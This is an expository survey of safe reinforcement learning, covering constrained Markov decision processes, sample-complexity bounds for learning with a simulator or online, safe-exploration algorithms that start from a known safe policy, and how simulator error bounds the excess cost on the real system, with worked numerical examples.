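# Safe reinforcement learning with simulators, Lyapunov functions and barrier functions built from system models

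## What safe learning requires and what a system model provides

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns how to act by trying actions and observing the rewards. Many of its best-known successes came in games, where a failed attempt only wastes computing time. Safe reinforcement learning deals with settings where a failed attempt can break a machine or injure a person. Some methods work from data alone, while others use a model of the system, which may be a simulator or a set of equations, to predict how the system responds to each action. With a simulator, the agent can make its mistakes in software. With equations, an engineer can prove that certain states and actions are safe before the machine moves. Either way, the guarantee applies to the real system only as far as the model describes it correctly.

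### Safety during training and safety afterwards

Standard algorithms learn partly by making mistakes. Epsilon-greedy exploration, a common rule, has the agent take a random action with some small probability at every step. Another rule, R-max, has it treat untried actions as promising. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that such rules make no attempt to avoid dangerous situations, even though a bad action may destroy the agent or trap it in states it cannot leave. An agent in a video game can start a new episode after a mistake, but the harm done when a car hits a pedestrian cannot be undone.

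Safety can therefore mean two things, which *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) illustrates with an autonomous car. The car should not crash while it is learning, and it should respect its safety constraints once it is in service. An algorithm can meet the second requirement without the first, for example by producing a safe policy after a thousand crashes. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021), the usual constrained methods typically satisfy their constraint only in the limit of long training, and may violate it an unbounded number of times on the way. These violations harm nobody if all the training happens in a simulator, but they matter a great deal when the agent learns on the machine itself. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives planetary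 exploration and healthcare as applications where researchers require the constraint to hold throughout training.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

At each time step $t$, the system is in a state $x_t$, for instance the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, and the agent chooses an action $u_t$. A policy $\pi$ assigns to each state an action or a probability distribution over actions. The transition probability $P(x' \mid x,u)$ is the chance that action $u$ in state $x$ leads to state $x'$. The states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward $r(x,u)$ for each step make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

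A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost $c(x,u)$ for each step and a budget $b$. The task is to find the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(x_t,u_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(x_t,u_t)\Big]\le b .$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps ahead has about 37 percent of the weight of an immediate one, and the discounted sum of rewards between 0 and 1 is at most $1/(1-\gamma)=100$. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call $1/(1-\gamma)$ the effective horizon because it measures how far ahead rewards still matter.

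The constraint limits only the average cost over runs, so individual runs can exceed the budget. Suppose an agent makes a single decision between a risky action with reward 1 and cost 1 and an idle action with reward 0 and cost 0, and the budget is one half. The best policy chooses each action with probability one half. Its expected cost equals the budget, but in half of all runs the cost is 1, twice the budget. Such randomness is normal in CMDPs. An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal deterministic policy, but Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, note that solving a CMDP requires searching among random policies as well.

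Discounting weakens the constraint further. Suppose a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the run, with $\gamma=0.99$ and a budget of 0.01. A policy that crashes at step 460 in every run stays within the budget, because each crash adds only $0.99^{460}\approx 0.0098$ to the discounted cost.

The alternative is to require, with probability one, that $c(x_t,u_t)$ not exceed a threshold at any step $t$. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the examples of a maximum torque on a motor, a minimum distance from an obstacle and a maximum drug dose. It describes such limits as significantly harder to handle than cumulative ones, because the policy must respect them whatever the random outcome. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing a safety constraint and connects this per-step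 form with the Lyapunov and barrier functions of control theory.

Wachi and his co-authors also use an inequality that links the two kinds of limit. The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. If each unsafe step counts as 1 against the budget, without discounting, a budget of 0.01 means that a run has at most a 1% chance of ever becoming unsafe, and only a budget of zero rules that out.

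A third option, between constraining the average and constraining every step, is to cap the total damage in each run. The policy's actions must then depend on how much damage has already occurred. In an example from Castellano and colleagues, going left earns a reward and causes one unit of damage, while going right ends the run. The best policy goes left exactly as often as the cap allows and then goes right. A policy that uses only the current state has no record of past damage, so to be safe it must always go right, which earns the least reward. Adding the remaining damage allowance to the state solves this problem.

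### Generative models and online access

How dangerous learning is depends on how the agent collects data. In reinforcement learning theory, a generative model is a simulator that accepts any state and action and returns a sampled next state. Chen and colleagues trace the idea to Kearns and Singh in 1999 and define each sample as an independent draw from the true transition probabilities. A generative model in this sense need not be a neural network, although the name is also used for programs that generate text or images. A hand-written physics program qualifies if it can be started from any state. A neural network trained on data to sample future states is a different object, and is always called a "learned generative model" here.

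A machine in the real world has online access, which *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2023) defines as being able only to start from an initial state and follow the dynamics from there. To find out how a car behaves on ice at high speed, an online learner has to drive fast on ice. A learner with a generative model can query the model about that state directly, so it doesn't need to explore, in the sense of travelling to a state to learn about it.

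Yin and colleagues study local access, an intermediate arrangement in which the agent may return to any state it has already visited. Most simulators can do this by saving and reloading their state. On Deep Sea, a test problem with a hard-to-reach reward, many agents solved the task easily with such resets but got no reward under online access. Full generative access also requires knowing which states are possible. For a robot arm, these are the combinations of position and velocity that physics permits.

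The guarantee also depends on whether the simulator samples the real task's transition probabilities or an approximation of them. Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, mention two cases. For an Atari game, the simulator is the task itself, so the theory applies directly. For autonomous driving, a simulator such as CARLA is a proxy for the road. A theorem about a policy learned there holds for CARLA's traffic and tyres, but doesn't account for how they differ from real ones. Theorems of this kind also cover only the policy that the algorithm finally returns, so the queries made during learning may include any number of simulated crashes.

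### Dynamics, safe sets and confidence bands

Engineers usually describe a machine by equations of motion instead of a table of probabilities. A convenient form splits the next state into a part they know and a part they do not:

$$x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t)+d(x_t,u_t).$$

Here $f$ is the nominal model that the designer works with, and $d$ is the model error, or residual. For a robot arm, $f$ might include the masses and lengths from the data sheet, and $d$ might include the friction in worn joints. In continuous time, the same split applies to the rate of change of the state. In *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, Kushwaha and Biron (2025) find a decisive shift since 2017 towards methods that use no explicit model. They still find it intuitive that a model should give stronger guarantees, because it gives the agent information about the system that the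 agent would otherwise have to gather by acting.

Engineers usually want to prove a property of a set of states. A safe set contains states the designer accepts and no failure states. It is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves. Kushwaha and Biron treat safety as forward invariance and warn that many CMDP algorithms limit the expected cost without guaranteeing this property for each trajectory.

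Sometimes no policy can keep a system within the set of acceptable states. A car one metre from a wall and heading towards it at motorway speed has not crashed yet, but no driver can stop it in time. Designers therefore look for a smaller set in which every state has an available action that keeps the system in the set. Two kinds of function help prove that a set has this property. A Lyapunov function $V$ is zero at a goal state, positive elsewhere, and decreases along every trajectory in a region, which proves that the system converges to the goal. A barrier function $h$ is nonnegative exactly on the safe set, and a condition on its rate of change keeps the system inside.

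Both kinds of proof need a bound on the unknown part $d$. A common way to get one from data is to use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that treats $d$ as a random function. The designer picks a kernel $k(z,z')$, which determines how strongly the values of $d$ at two inputs are correlated, where each input $z=(x,u)$ is a state and an action. A popular choice is $k(z,z')=\exp(-\|z-z'\|^2/2\ell^2)$, where the length scale $\ell$ sets how far apart two inputs must be before the values of $d$ can differ substantially. If $d$ has several components, each gets its own Gaussian process.

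Suppose the prior guess is zero with variance one, and a single noise-free measurement at $z_0$ gives the value $y$. The prediction at any other input $z$ then has mean and variance

$$\mu(z)=k(z,z_0)\,y,\qquad \sigma^2(z)=1-k(z,z_0)^2 .$$

The standard deviation $\sigma$ is about 0.10 at a tenth of a length scale from the measurement and 0.80 at one length scale. At three length scales, the measurement provides practically no information. With more data, the same formulas are written with matrices.

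The confidence band is the interval from $\mu(z)-\beta\sigma(z)$ to $\mu(z)+\beta\sigma(z)$. If the statistical model is right, the band with $\beta=2$ contains the true value at a single chosen input with about 95 percent probability. A moving system passes through many states, so a safety proof needs a band that contains $d$ at all relevant inputs at once. This requires a larger $\beta$ and an assumption about how smooth $d$ is, as measured by the chosen kernel. If the designer sets $\ell$ too long, the band is too narrow between data points, and the error may not show up in the data until the system reaches those inputs.

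### Why some prior knowledge is needed

Safe learning requires some prior knowledge, such as the smoothness assumption. Suppose an agent has $n$ possible first actions and faces one of $n$ possible worlds, where in world $i$ every action except action $i$ is fatal. Before its first move the agent has seen nothing, so it must choose in the same way in every world. However it randomises, some action $i$ has a probability of at most $1/n$, so in world $i$ the agent dies on its first move with probability at least $1-1/n$. A better learning algorithm cannot help, because the agent has nothing to learn from before that move.

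Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the difficulty by assuming ergodicity, meaning that from every state a suitable policy can reach every other state. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, note that such a world holds no real danger, since the agent can recover from every mistake. They drop this assumption and prove a theorem about agents whose performance is certain to approach the best achievable in every computable environment. The theorem requires only that, in the true environment, no course of action yields near-maximal reward forever. Such an agent must keep trying everything, so any given event will, with probability one, either happen or become permanently out of reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or becomes unable to bring about its destruction,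 which the paper calls incapacitation.

This is consistent with the agent being optimal, because the definition compares the agent only with what is still possible from its present position. An agent that has fallen into a pit counts as optimal if it does as well as any agent could from there. Regret, the reward lost relative to following an optimal policy from the start, would include the loss from the fall, and *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) reports that regret bounds are therefore impossible in general environments.

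The theorem assumes that the agent must succeed in *every* computable environment. It does not apply to an agent that may rule out some environments in advance, and ruling out even a few can help a lot. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that if one of two options involves a tiger, an agent needs very little prior knowledge about tigers to see which is safer. In practice, engineers often hard-code the avoidance of known catastrophes, though the paper expects this to become harder as agents act more autonomously in more complex settings. Cohen and colleagues supply the prior knowledge through a mentor who explores on the agent's behalf. In the limit, their agent performs at least as well as the mentor and hardly ever defers to the mentor.

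In control problems, the prior knowledge is usually a nominal model with a bound on its error, often together with an initial policy that is already safe. A 2017 method by Berkenkamp and colleagues learns the dynamics with a Gaussian process and needs such a policy to start from. Kushwaha and Biron list this requirement among the method's drawbacks, but given the argument above, some requirement of this kind is hard to avoid.

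### Two examples

Two small systems will serve to test the methods. The first is a vehicle driving straight at a wall. Its state is the pair $(p,v)$, where $p\ge 0$ is the distance to the wall and $v\ge 0$ the speed towards it. The action $u$ is the deceleration, with negative values for speeding up, so that

$$\dot p=-v,\qquad \dot v=-u,\qquad u\le a,$$

where a dot marks a rate of change. The maximum deceleration $a$ is an actuation limit, a bound on what the brakes can do whatever the controller asks of them. The vehicle must never hit the wall, while a learned policy earns reward for getting close to it quickly. The designer has a figure for $a$ from tests on a dry road, and the road may be wet.

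The second system has a single number $x$ as its state and moves in discrete steps:

$$x_{t+1}=g\,x_t+u_t,\qquad -1\le u_t\le 1,\qquad g>1 .$$

The goal is $x=0$. Without input, the state is multiplied by $g$ at every step, so with $g=1.5$ a deviation of 0.1 becomes 0.15, then 0.225, and passes 1 at the sixth step. The action has to counteract this growth, but its magnitude is at most 1. If the designer believes the factor is $\hat g$ when it is really $g$, the residual is $d(x,u)=(g-\hat g)\,x$, which is zero at the goal and grows with the distance from it.

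## Learning a constrained policy by querying a simulator

A learner with a generative model does not need to explore, so the difficulty of a CMDP is measured by the number of samples required, called the sample complexity. This is the number an algorithm needs to return, with high probability, a policy whose expected reward is within a small error $\varepsilon$ of the best that the budget allows. Under relaxed feasibility, the returned policy may exceed the budget by up to $\varepsilon$, so $C(\pi)\le b+\varepsilon$. Under strict feasibility, it must satisfy $C(\pi)\le b$. The basic results concern tabular problems, which have a finite number $S$ of states and $A$ of actions. The learner knows the rewards and costs, which lie between 0 and 1, but has to estimate the transition probabilities.

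*Learning with Safety Constraints* (HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues, 2020) gave an early answer for tasks that end after $H$ steps. Its algorithm samples every state-action pair equally often and counts how often each next state occurs. Because of sampling error, there may be no policy that stays within the budget in the estimated model, a difficulty that ordinary Markov decision processes do not have. The algorithm therefore considers all models compatible with the samples and searches for the best pair of a policy and a compatible model in which that policy meets the budget. It needs about $S^2AH^3/\varepsilon^2$ samples and guarantees relaxed feasibility. Adding constraints requires few extra samples, since the sample count depends only logarithmically on the number of constraints. The second factor of $S$ comes from the proof, which requires the estimates to be accurate for every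 possible policy at once.

### The primal-dual algorithm

Vaswani and colleagues removed that factor and also solved the strict problem. Their algorithm has five steps.

1. Query the simulator $N$ times for every state-action pair. The estimate $\hat P(x'\mid x,u)$ is the fraction of these samples that ended in $x'$.
2. Add a small random number, uniform between 0 and $\omega$, to each reward $r(x,u)$.
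3. Replace the budget $b$ with a slightly different budget $b'$, looser for relaxed feasibility and tighter for strict feasibility.
4. Start with a multiplier $\lambda_0=0$ and alternate for $T$ rounds between the updates
$$\hat\pi_t=\arg\max_\pi\big[\hat J(\pi)-\lambda_t\hat C(\pi)\big],\qquad \lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\big(\hat C(\hat\pi_t)-b'\big),$$
where the hats mark values computed with $\hat P$ and the altered rewards, and $\eta$ is a step size. After each update, move $\lambda_{t+1}$ into a fixed interval $[0,U]$ and round it to the nearest point of a fine grid.
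5. Return the mixture of $\hat\pi_0,\dots,\hat\pi_{T-1}$, which picks one of these policies at random with equal probability.

The multiplier $\lambda_t$ sets how much each unit of cost reduces the reward. With $\lambda_t$ fixed, the constraint disappears, and the best policy solves an ordinary Markov decision process with reward $r-\lambda_t c$, for which fast solvers exist. The multiplier then increases if this policy's cost exceeds the budget and decreases if its cost is below the budget. The method is called primal-dual because optimisation theory calls the policy the primal variable and the multiplier the dual variable.

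The one-decision task from the previous section shows why the algorithm returns a mixture. The risky action has reward 1 and cost 1, the idle action has neither, and the budget is one half. The solver chooses the risky action when the Lagrange multiplier is below 1 and the idle action when it is above 1, so no value of the multiplier makes it prefer the optimal policy, which takes each action half the time. With $\eta=0.3$, the multiplier rises by 0.15 each time the solver picks the risky action. The solver picks it seven times, until the multiplier reaches 1.05, and then alternates between the two actions. After 100 rounds the mixture contains the risky action 53 times, so its expected cost is 0.53. After 1,000 rounds the expected cost is 0.503. In general, Vaswani and colleagues prove that the mixture comes within an error $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ of the best policy for the estimated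 model, in both reward and cost, after a number of rounds proportional to $1/\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}^2$. The rounds take computing time but no further samples.

The random numbers in step 2 and the grid in step 4 are there for the statistical analysis. Each $\hat\pi_t$ depends on the samples used to evaluate it, so error bounds for a policy fixed in advance do not apply. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues therefore used bounds that hold for all policies at once. Vaswani and colleagues need bounds only for the policies that the solver can return. The random numbers break ties, so that with high probability the best action in each state is better than the second best by at least a fixed amount. Small changes to the estimates then leave the solution unchanged, so the proof can treat it almost as if it did not depend on the samples for any one state-action pair. The grid limits the Lagrange multiplier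 to a finite number of values, and the bound grows only with the logarithm of that number. For relaxed feasibility, the random numbers change the expected reward of any policy by at most $\varepsilon/8$.

### How many samples the two guarantees need

With $N$ samples per pair, the estimated reward and cost of the relevant policies are off by about $1/\sqrt{N(1-\gamma)^3}$, up to logarithms. Setting this error to $\varepsilon$ and multiplying by the number of pairs gives the bound for relaxed feasibility,

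$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}.$$

The algorithm loosens the budget to $b'=b+\tfrac38\varepsilon$ so that sampling error does not exclude the optimal policy. The finite number of rounds can add another $\tfrac14\varepsilon$ to the cost and estimation error another $\tfrac38\varepsilon$, so the cost can exceed $b$ by up to $\varepsilon$ in total. An unconstrained Markov decision process already needs this many samples, so under relaxed feasibility the constraint adds almost nothing to the number of samples required.

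For strict feasibility, the algorithm must tighten the budget by some $\Delta$ that exceeds all its errors, and the tightening costs reward. The loss depends on the Slater constant $\zeta$, the largest amount by which any policy can stay under the budget. Suppose the optimal policy spends exactly $b$ and the most cautious policy spends $b-\zeta$. Following the cautious policy with probability $\Delta/\zeta$ and the optimal one otherwise brings the expected cost down to $b-\Delta$. This sacrifices at most a fraction $\Delta/\zeta$ of the largest possible reward, $1/(1-\gamma)$. To keep the loss near $\varepsilon$, the algorithm can tighten the budget only by about

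$$\Delta\approx\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta,$$

and it must estimate the cost at least that precisely. Putting $\Delta$ in place of $\varepsilon$ in the relaxed bound gives

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}.$$

When $\zeta$ is small, tightening the budget slightly uses up much of the available slack and can greatly reduce reward. Suppose one action earns reward 1 at a cost equal to the budget, and the only alternative earns no reward but has a cost lower by $\zeta$. Tightening the budget by 0.01 then forces the policy to choose the alternative 2 percent of the time if $\zeta=0.5$, but all the time if $\zeta=0.01$. The optimal multiplier, which is the weight on cost, can likewise grow in proportion to $1/\zeta$.

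In general, no algorithm can avoid needing this many samples. Vaswani and colleagues construct a family of $SA+1$ problems that differ only in the probability of staying in one state under one action. An algorithm that mistakes one problem for another either violates the constraint or earns too little reward. Telling them apart takes as many samples as the strict bound, up to logarithmic factors, provided that $\gamma$ is close enough to 1 and $\varepsilon$ is small.

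### A worked example

Take $S=100$, $A=10$, $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\zeta=0.5$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, relaxed feasibility needs

$$\frac{100\cdot 10}{0.1^3\cdot 0.1^2}=10^8$$

samples, or 100,000 for each state-action pair. Strict feasibility needs

$$\frac{100\cdot 10}{0.1^5\cdot 0.1^2\cdot 0.5^2}=4\times10^{10},$$

which is 400 times as many. The ratio of the two bounds is $1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)^2$, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$. Total discounted cost can range from 0 to 10 in this example, and the most cautious policy stays only 0.5 under the budget, a twentieth of that range. Squaring 20 gives the factor of 400.

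These figures are useful for comparing settings but not for planning an experiment. At a 4 percent chance of failure, the constants and logarithms in the proofs multiply the relaxed figure by a few hundred thousand and the strict figure by about a billion. The algorithm also needs a lot of computation. Even without constants, the theorem for relaxed feasibility requires $10^8$ rounds, and each round solves a Markov decision process. The algorithm takes $\zeta$ as an input too, but it can estimate $\zeta$ to within a factor of two with only about $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\zeta^2)$ extra queries, or 4 million here.

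Safety applications tend to have a small $\zeta$. Costs are never negative, so a policy can stay under the budget by at most the budget itself, and $\zeta\le b$. If a crash costs 1 and the budget is 0.01, then $\zeta$ is at most 0.01 and the strict bound rises to at least $10^{14}$ samples. This is the worst case for that $\zeta$, and a particular task may need far fewer. If the budget is zero, which forbids crashes altogether, $\zeta$ is also zero and the strict theorem no longer applies. Relaxed feasibility doesn't depend on $\zeta$, but at $\varepsilon=0.1$ it would allow an expected cost of 0.11, eleven times the budget. Limiting the excess to a tenth of the budget would require $\varepsilon=0.001$, which takes $10^{12}$ samples.

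### Large state spaces and long-run averages

A robot with continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many states, for which the tabular bounds are useless. Liu, Yang and Vaswani therefore assume that rewards, costs and transition probabilities are all linear functions of $d$ known features of the state and action. Their algorithm queries only a small set of state-action pairs, roughly $d$ of them, whose features represent all the others well. The bounds become

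$$\frac{d^2}{(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2}\quad\text{(relaxed)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{d^2}{(1-\gamma)^6\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\quad\text{(strict)}.$$

With 20 features and the other numbers as before, the relaxed bound is $4\times10^8$, regardless of the number of states. Its dependence on $d$ and $\varepsilon$ is close to the best possible, but it exceeds the known lower bound by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The method also works with any solver for ordinary Markov decision processes and any routine for estimating a policy's cost, and it converts their errors into a guarantee for the constrained problem. Applied to a table of states, it recovers the bounds of Vaswani and co-authors.

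The linearity assumption is strong, and someone must supply features for which it holds. Without such features, the theorem does not protect against a policy that exploits the mismatch.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) replaces discounted totals with long-run averages per step. Two quantities replace the effective horizon. $B$ bounds the expected time before the system settles into the states it will keep revisiting, and $W$ bounds how much the starting state can affect the accumulated reward or cost. The algorithm solves a discounted problem with $\gamma$ very close to 1, and needs about $SA(B+W)/\varepsilon^2$ samples for relaxed feasibility and $SA(B+W)/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ for strict feasibility, under a condition on the variance of the returns. The strict-feasibility bound matches a lower bound for algorithms that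 sample all state-action pairs equally often.

Averaging suits recurring costs, such as power consumption, because late costs count as much as early ones. It suits accidents less well, because a single crash with a cost of 1 has no effect on an average over infinitely many steps unless the designer also assigns a cost to every step the machine spends wrecked.

### Learning the same policy without a simulator

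HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues noted that a learner may be unable to reach some states at will, and that others may be unsafe to sample often. Even so, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) show in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* that learning online need not take more samples than learning with a generative model.

Their algorithm learns over repeated episodes of $H$ steps. It adds a bonus to the estimated reward of rarely tried actions and subtracts one from their estimated cost, which makes unfamiliar actions look attractive and steers the learner towards them. It then runs primal-dual updates much like those above, follows the resulting mixture for one episode and records what happens. It recomputes its transition estimates only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, a device that limits the dependence between estimates and policies. At the end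 it returns the mixture of the policies from all episodes. The number of episodes it needs is about

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\quad\text{(relaxed)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\quad\text{(strict)}.$$

These are the bounds for a generative model, with $H$ in place of $1/(1-\gamma)$. The lower bound also applies to online learning, because a learner with a generative model can imitate online access by generating whole episodes, so it could use any online method that beat the bound to do the same, which is impossible. The settings differ slightly, since the online result counts episodes of $H$ steps and allows the transition probabilities to change from one step of an episode to the next. With $H=10$, the example again gives $10^8$ and $4\times10^{10}$, now in episodes.

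In the tabular case, then, the simulator no longer reduces the number of samples needed, at least to the order of magnitude that the theory measures. Its remaining advantage is that failures in it are harmless. For online learning, Liu, Li and Yang bound only the sum over all episodes of expected cost minus budget, so an episode under budget can offset one over budget. In the strict version of the example, with constants dropped, the bound allows this sum to reach about $10^8$ units of cost before the tightened budget brings it down again. If a unit of cost is a crash, the theorem does not rule out about a hundred million more crashes than the budget allows, though the true number may be much lower.

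*Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* (2026) studies online learning in problems where a few features determine the transitions but the learner has to discover them. Over $K$ rounds, both the lost reward and the excess cost grow at most as $K^{3/4}$, so halving the bound on the average error takes 16 times as many rounds, compared with 4 times in the tabular case. There is no matching lower bound, so this slower rate may not be necessary. Each round uses $2H+1$ trajectories, and the violation bound leaves out the costs of the many that serve only to learn the features.

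### Staying within the budget while learning

An online learner can be much safer if it starts with a policy that it knows to be strictly safe. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) assumes such a policy, with a known expected cost $c_0<b$. Its algorithm is optimistic about rewards and pessimistic about costs, adding the uncertainty to the cost estimate where Liu, Li and Yang subtract it. The algorithm repeats the safe policy until it has enough data to bring that policy's pessimistic cost estimate below the midpoint between $c_0$ and $b$. After that, it chooses the policy with the highest optimistic reward estimate among those whose pessimistic cost estimate is within the budget. With high probability, the policy used in every episode has an expected cost of at most $b$.

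This protection makes learning slower, at least in the proofs. The total reward lost over $K$ episodes is about

$$\frac{H^3}{b-c_0}\sqrt{S^3AK}.$$

Dividing by $K$ and solving for an average loss of $\varepsilon$ gives $S^3AH^6/((b-c_0)^2\varepsilon^2)$ episodes. If the known policy is as cautious as possible, so that $b-c_0=\zeta$, this is $S^2H$ times the strict bound of Liu, Li and Yang, which is a factor of 100,000 in the example. Part of this gap comes from a looser analysis, and it is unknown how much comes from the safety requirement itself.

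A second algorithm in the same 2021 paper applies when the learner knows that a strictly safe policy with cost $c_0$ exists but doesn't know the policy itself. The algorithm keeps the total excess cost below a constant, however long learning continues, but the constant is too large to be much use in practice. Its leading term is $S^3AH^5/(b-c_0)^2$, which is about $4\times10^{12}$ in the example with $b-c_0=0.5$.

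In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) extend the zero-violation guarantee to tasks with several competing rewards, and to limits on the expected cost of individual steps as well as whole episodes. The guarantee still requires a safe policy to start from. For driving, they suggest this could be a conservative rule-based controller with strict speed limits. If the learner has the policy but doesn't know its cost, it can run the policy to estimate the cost cautiously without any violation. If it has neither, it again incurs a constant amount of excess cost. This is consistent with the previous section's argument that safe learning requires some prior knowledge.

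Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, use neither a simulator nor a table of transition estimates. They adjust the parameters of a policy, such as the weights of a neural network, to increase

$$J(\pi)+\eta\log\big(b-C(\pi)\big).$$

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the budget, so with small enough steps the search stays within the budget. It penalises policies by their expected cost, unlike the barrier functions of control theory, which are defined on states. The search must start from a strictly safe policy, since the logarithm is undefined otherwise. With high probability, every policy in the search meets the constraint, and the last one is near-optimal, apart from an error due to the limits of the chosen policy class. The method needs about $\varepsilon^{-6}$ samples to reduce the remaining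 error to $\varepsilon$, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes 64 times as many. A comparable method that guarantees the constraint only on average over its policies needs $\varepsilon^{-4}$.

### What the simulator-based guarantee covers

The theorems for a generative model bound an expected cost, but the actual cost also varies with which policy is drawn from the mixture that the algorithm returns. In the one-decision example, the mixture contains a policy that always takes the risky action and one that never does. An engineer who draws one at random and installs it permanently in a machine has about an even chance of installing a policy that costs twice the budget. Wei and colleagues define their mixtures this way, with one draw at the start that the system follows forever. Li and colleagues instead average how often the policies visit each state and take each action there, and return a single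 policy that randomises at every step.

A designer who cares about individual runs can constrain the probability of exceeding the budget. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, require the total discounted cost of a run to exceed $b$ with probability at most $p$. Their policies keep track of the remaining budget, as in the example of Castellano and colleagues. The algorithm computes an upper bound on the violation probability of each candidate policy, and all candidates share the same simulator samples. It needs about

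$$\frac{SA}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{\rho^2}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

samples to find a policy that meets the requirement and does nearly as well as the best policy with a violation probability of at most $p-\rho$. With $\rho=0.01$ and the other numbers of the example, this comes to $2\times10^8$. One cannot compare it directly with the $4\times10^{10}$ for strict feasibility, because $\rho$ and $\zeta$ measure different kinds of room. The result also assumes that each action has only a few possible outcomes and that a planning program can solve the resulting optimisation problem, which may be very hard to compute.

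All these guarantees cover only the returned policy, and only under the simulator's transition probabilities. More queries cannot correct a wrong simulator. If the simulator of the vehicle approaching the wall uses a dry-road braking figure, forty billion queries determine the dry-road probabilities very precisely but give no information about how the vehicle brakes in the wet.

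## How simulator error reaches the real system

A policy that stays within its budget in a simulator can exceed it on the real system, because small errors in the predicted transitions accumulate over a run. The largest error at any one step gives a bound on the excess, but this bound is too loose to be much use for long tasks. Researchers have therefore tried to build caution into training.

### A bound on the excess cost

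Let $P$ be the simulator's transition probabilities and $P^*$ the real ones, and let $C(\pi)$ and $C^*(\pi)$ be the expected costs of a policy $\pi$ under each. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Suppose the distance between the simulated and real next-state distributions is at most $\delta$ for every state and action, and each step costs between 0 and $c_{\max}$.

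Consider a run that follows the real system for the first $t$ steps and the simulator from then on. Increasing $t$ by one replaces a single simulated transition with a real one. If $F(x)$ is the expected discounted cost that the policy incurs in the simulator from state $x$ onwards, adding up the effects of all these replacements gives

$$C^*(\pi)-C(\pi)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{x'}\big(P^*(x'\mid x_t,u_t)-P(x'\mid x_t,u_t)\big)F(x')\Big],$$

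where the expectation is over runs of the real system. Since $F$ lies between 0 and $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, misplacing a fraction $\delta$ of the probability changes the inner sum by at most $\delta c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The weights $\gamma^{t+1}$ add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so

$$C^*(\pi)\le C(\pi)+\frac{\gamma\,c_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\delta .$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $c_{\max}=1$, the factor in front of $\delta$ is 9,900. An error of 0.01 per step then allows an excess of 99. The largest possible total is 100, so the bound rules out almost nothing. An error of 0.0001 per step allows an excess of 0.99.

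This result is known as the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual derivation lets the model misplace a new fraction $\delta$ at every step, until it has misplaced more than the whole probability. They track how much the real and simulated distributions still overlap, and obtain the exact worst case. For known costs between 0 and 1 it is

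$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)},$$

which is 49.7 for an error of one percent and 0.98 for an error of 0.0001. A two-state example attains it. In terms of costs, the simulator contains a machine that never breaks, while the real machine breaks with probability $\delta$ at each step and then costs 1 per step forever. A one percent error can therefore use up half of the largest possible cost, even under the best bound.

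The bound is much smaller if a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the run. Future cost then never exceeds 1, so the bound loses one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and a one percent error gives a bound of 0.99 on the excess. But budgets in such tasks are small, and to keep the bound below a budget of 0.01, the simulator's error must be about 0.0001 or less.

### Why the actual error is often smaller

The formula for $C^*(\pi)-C(\pi)$ averages over the states the policy visits, so errors elsewhere have no effect. If the simulator is off by one percent, but only in states that account for one percent of the discounted visits, the bound falls from 99 to 0.99. Errors that make the simulated cost too high can also cancel errors that make it too low.

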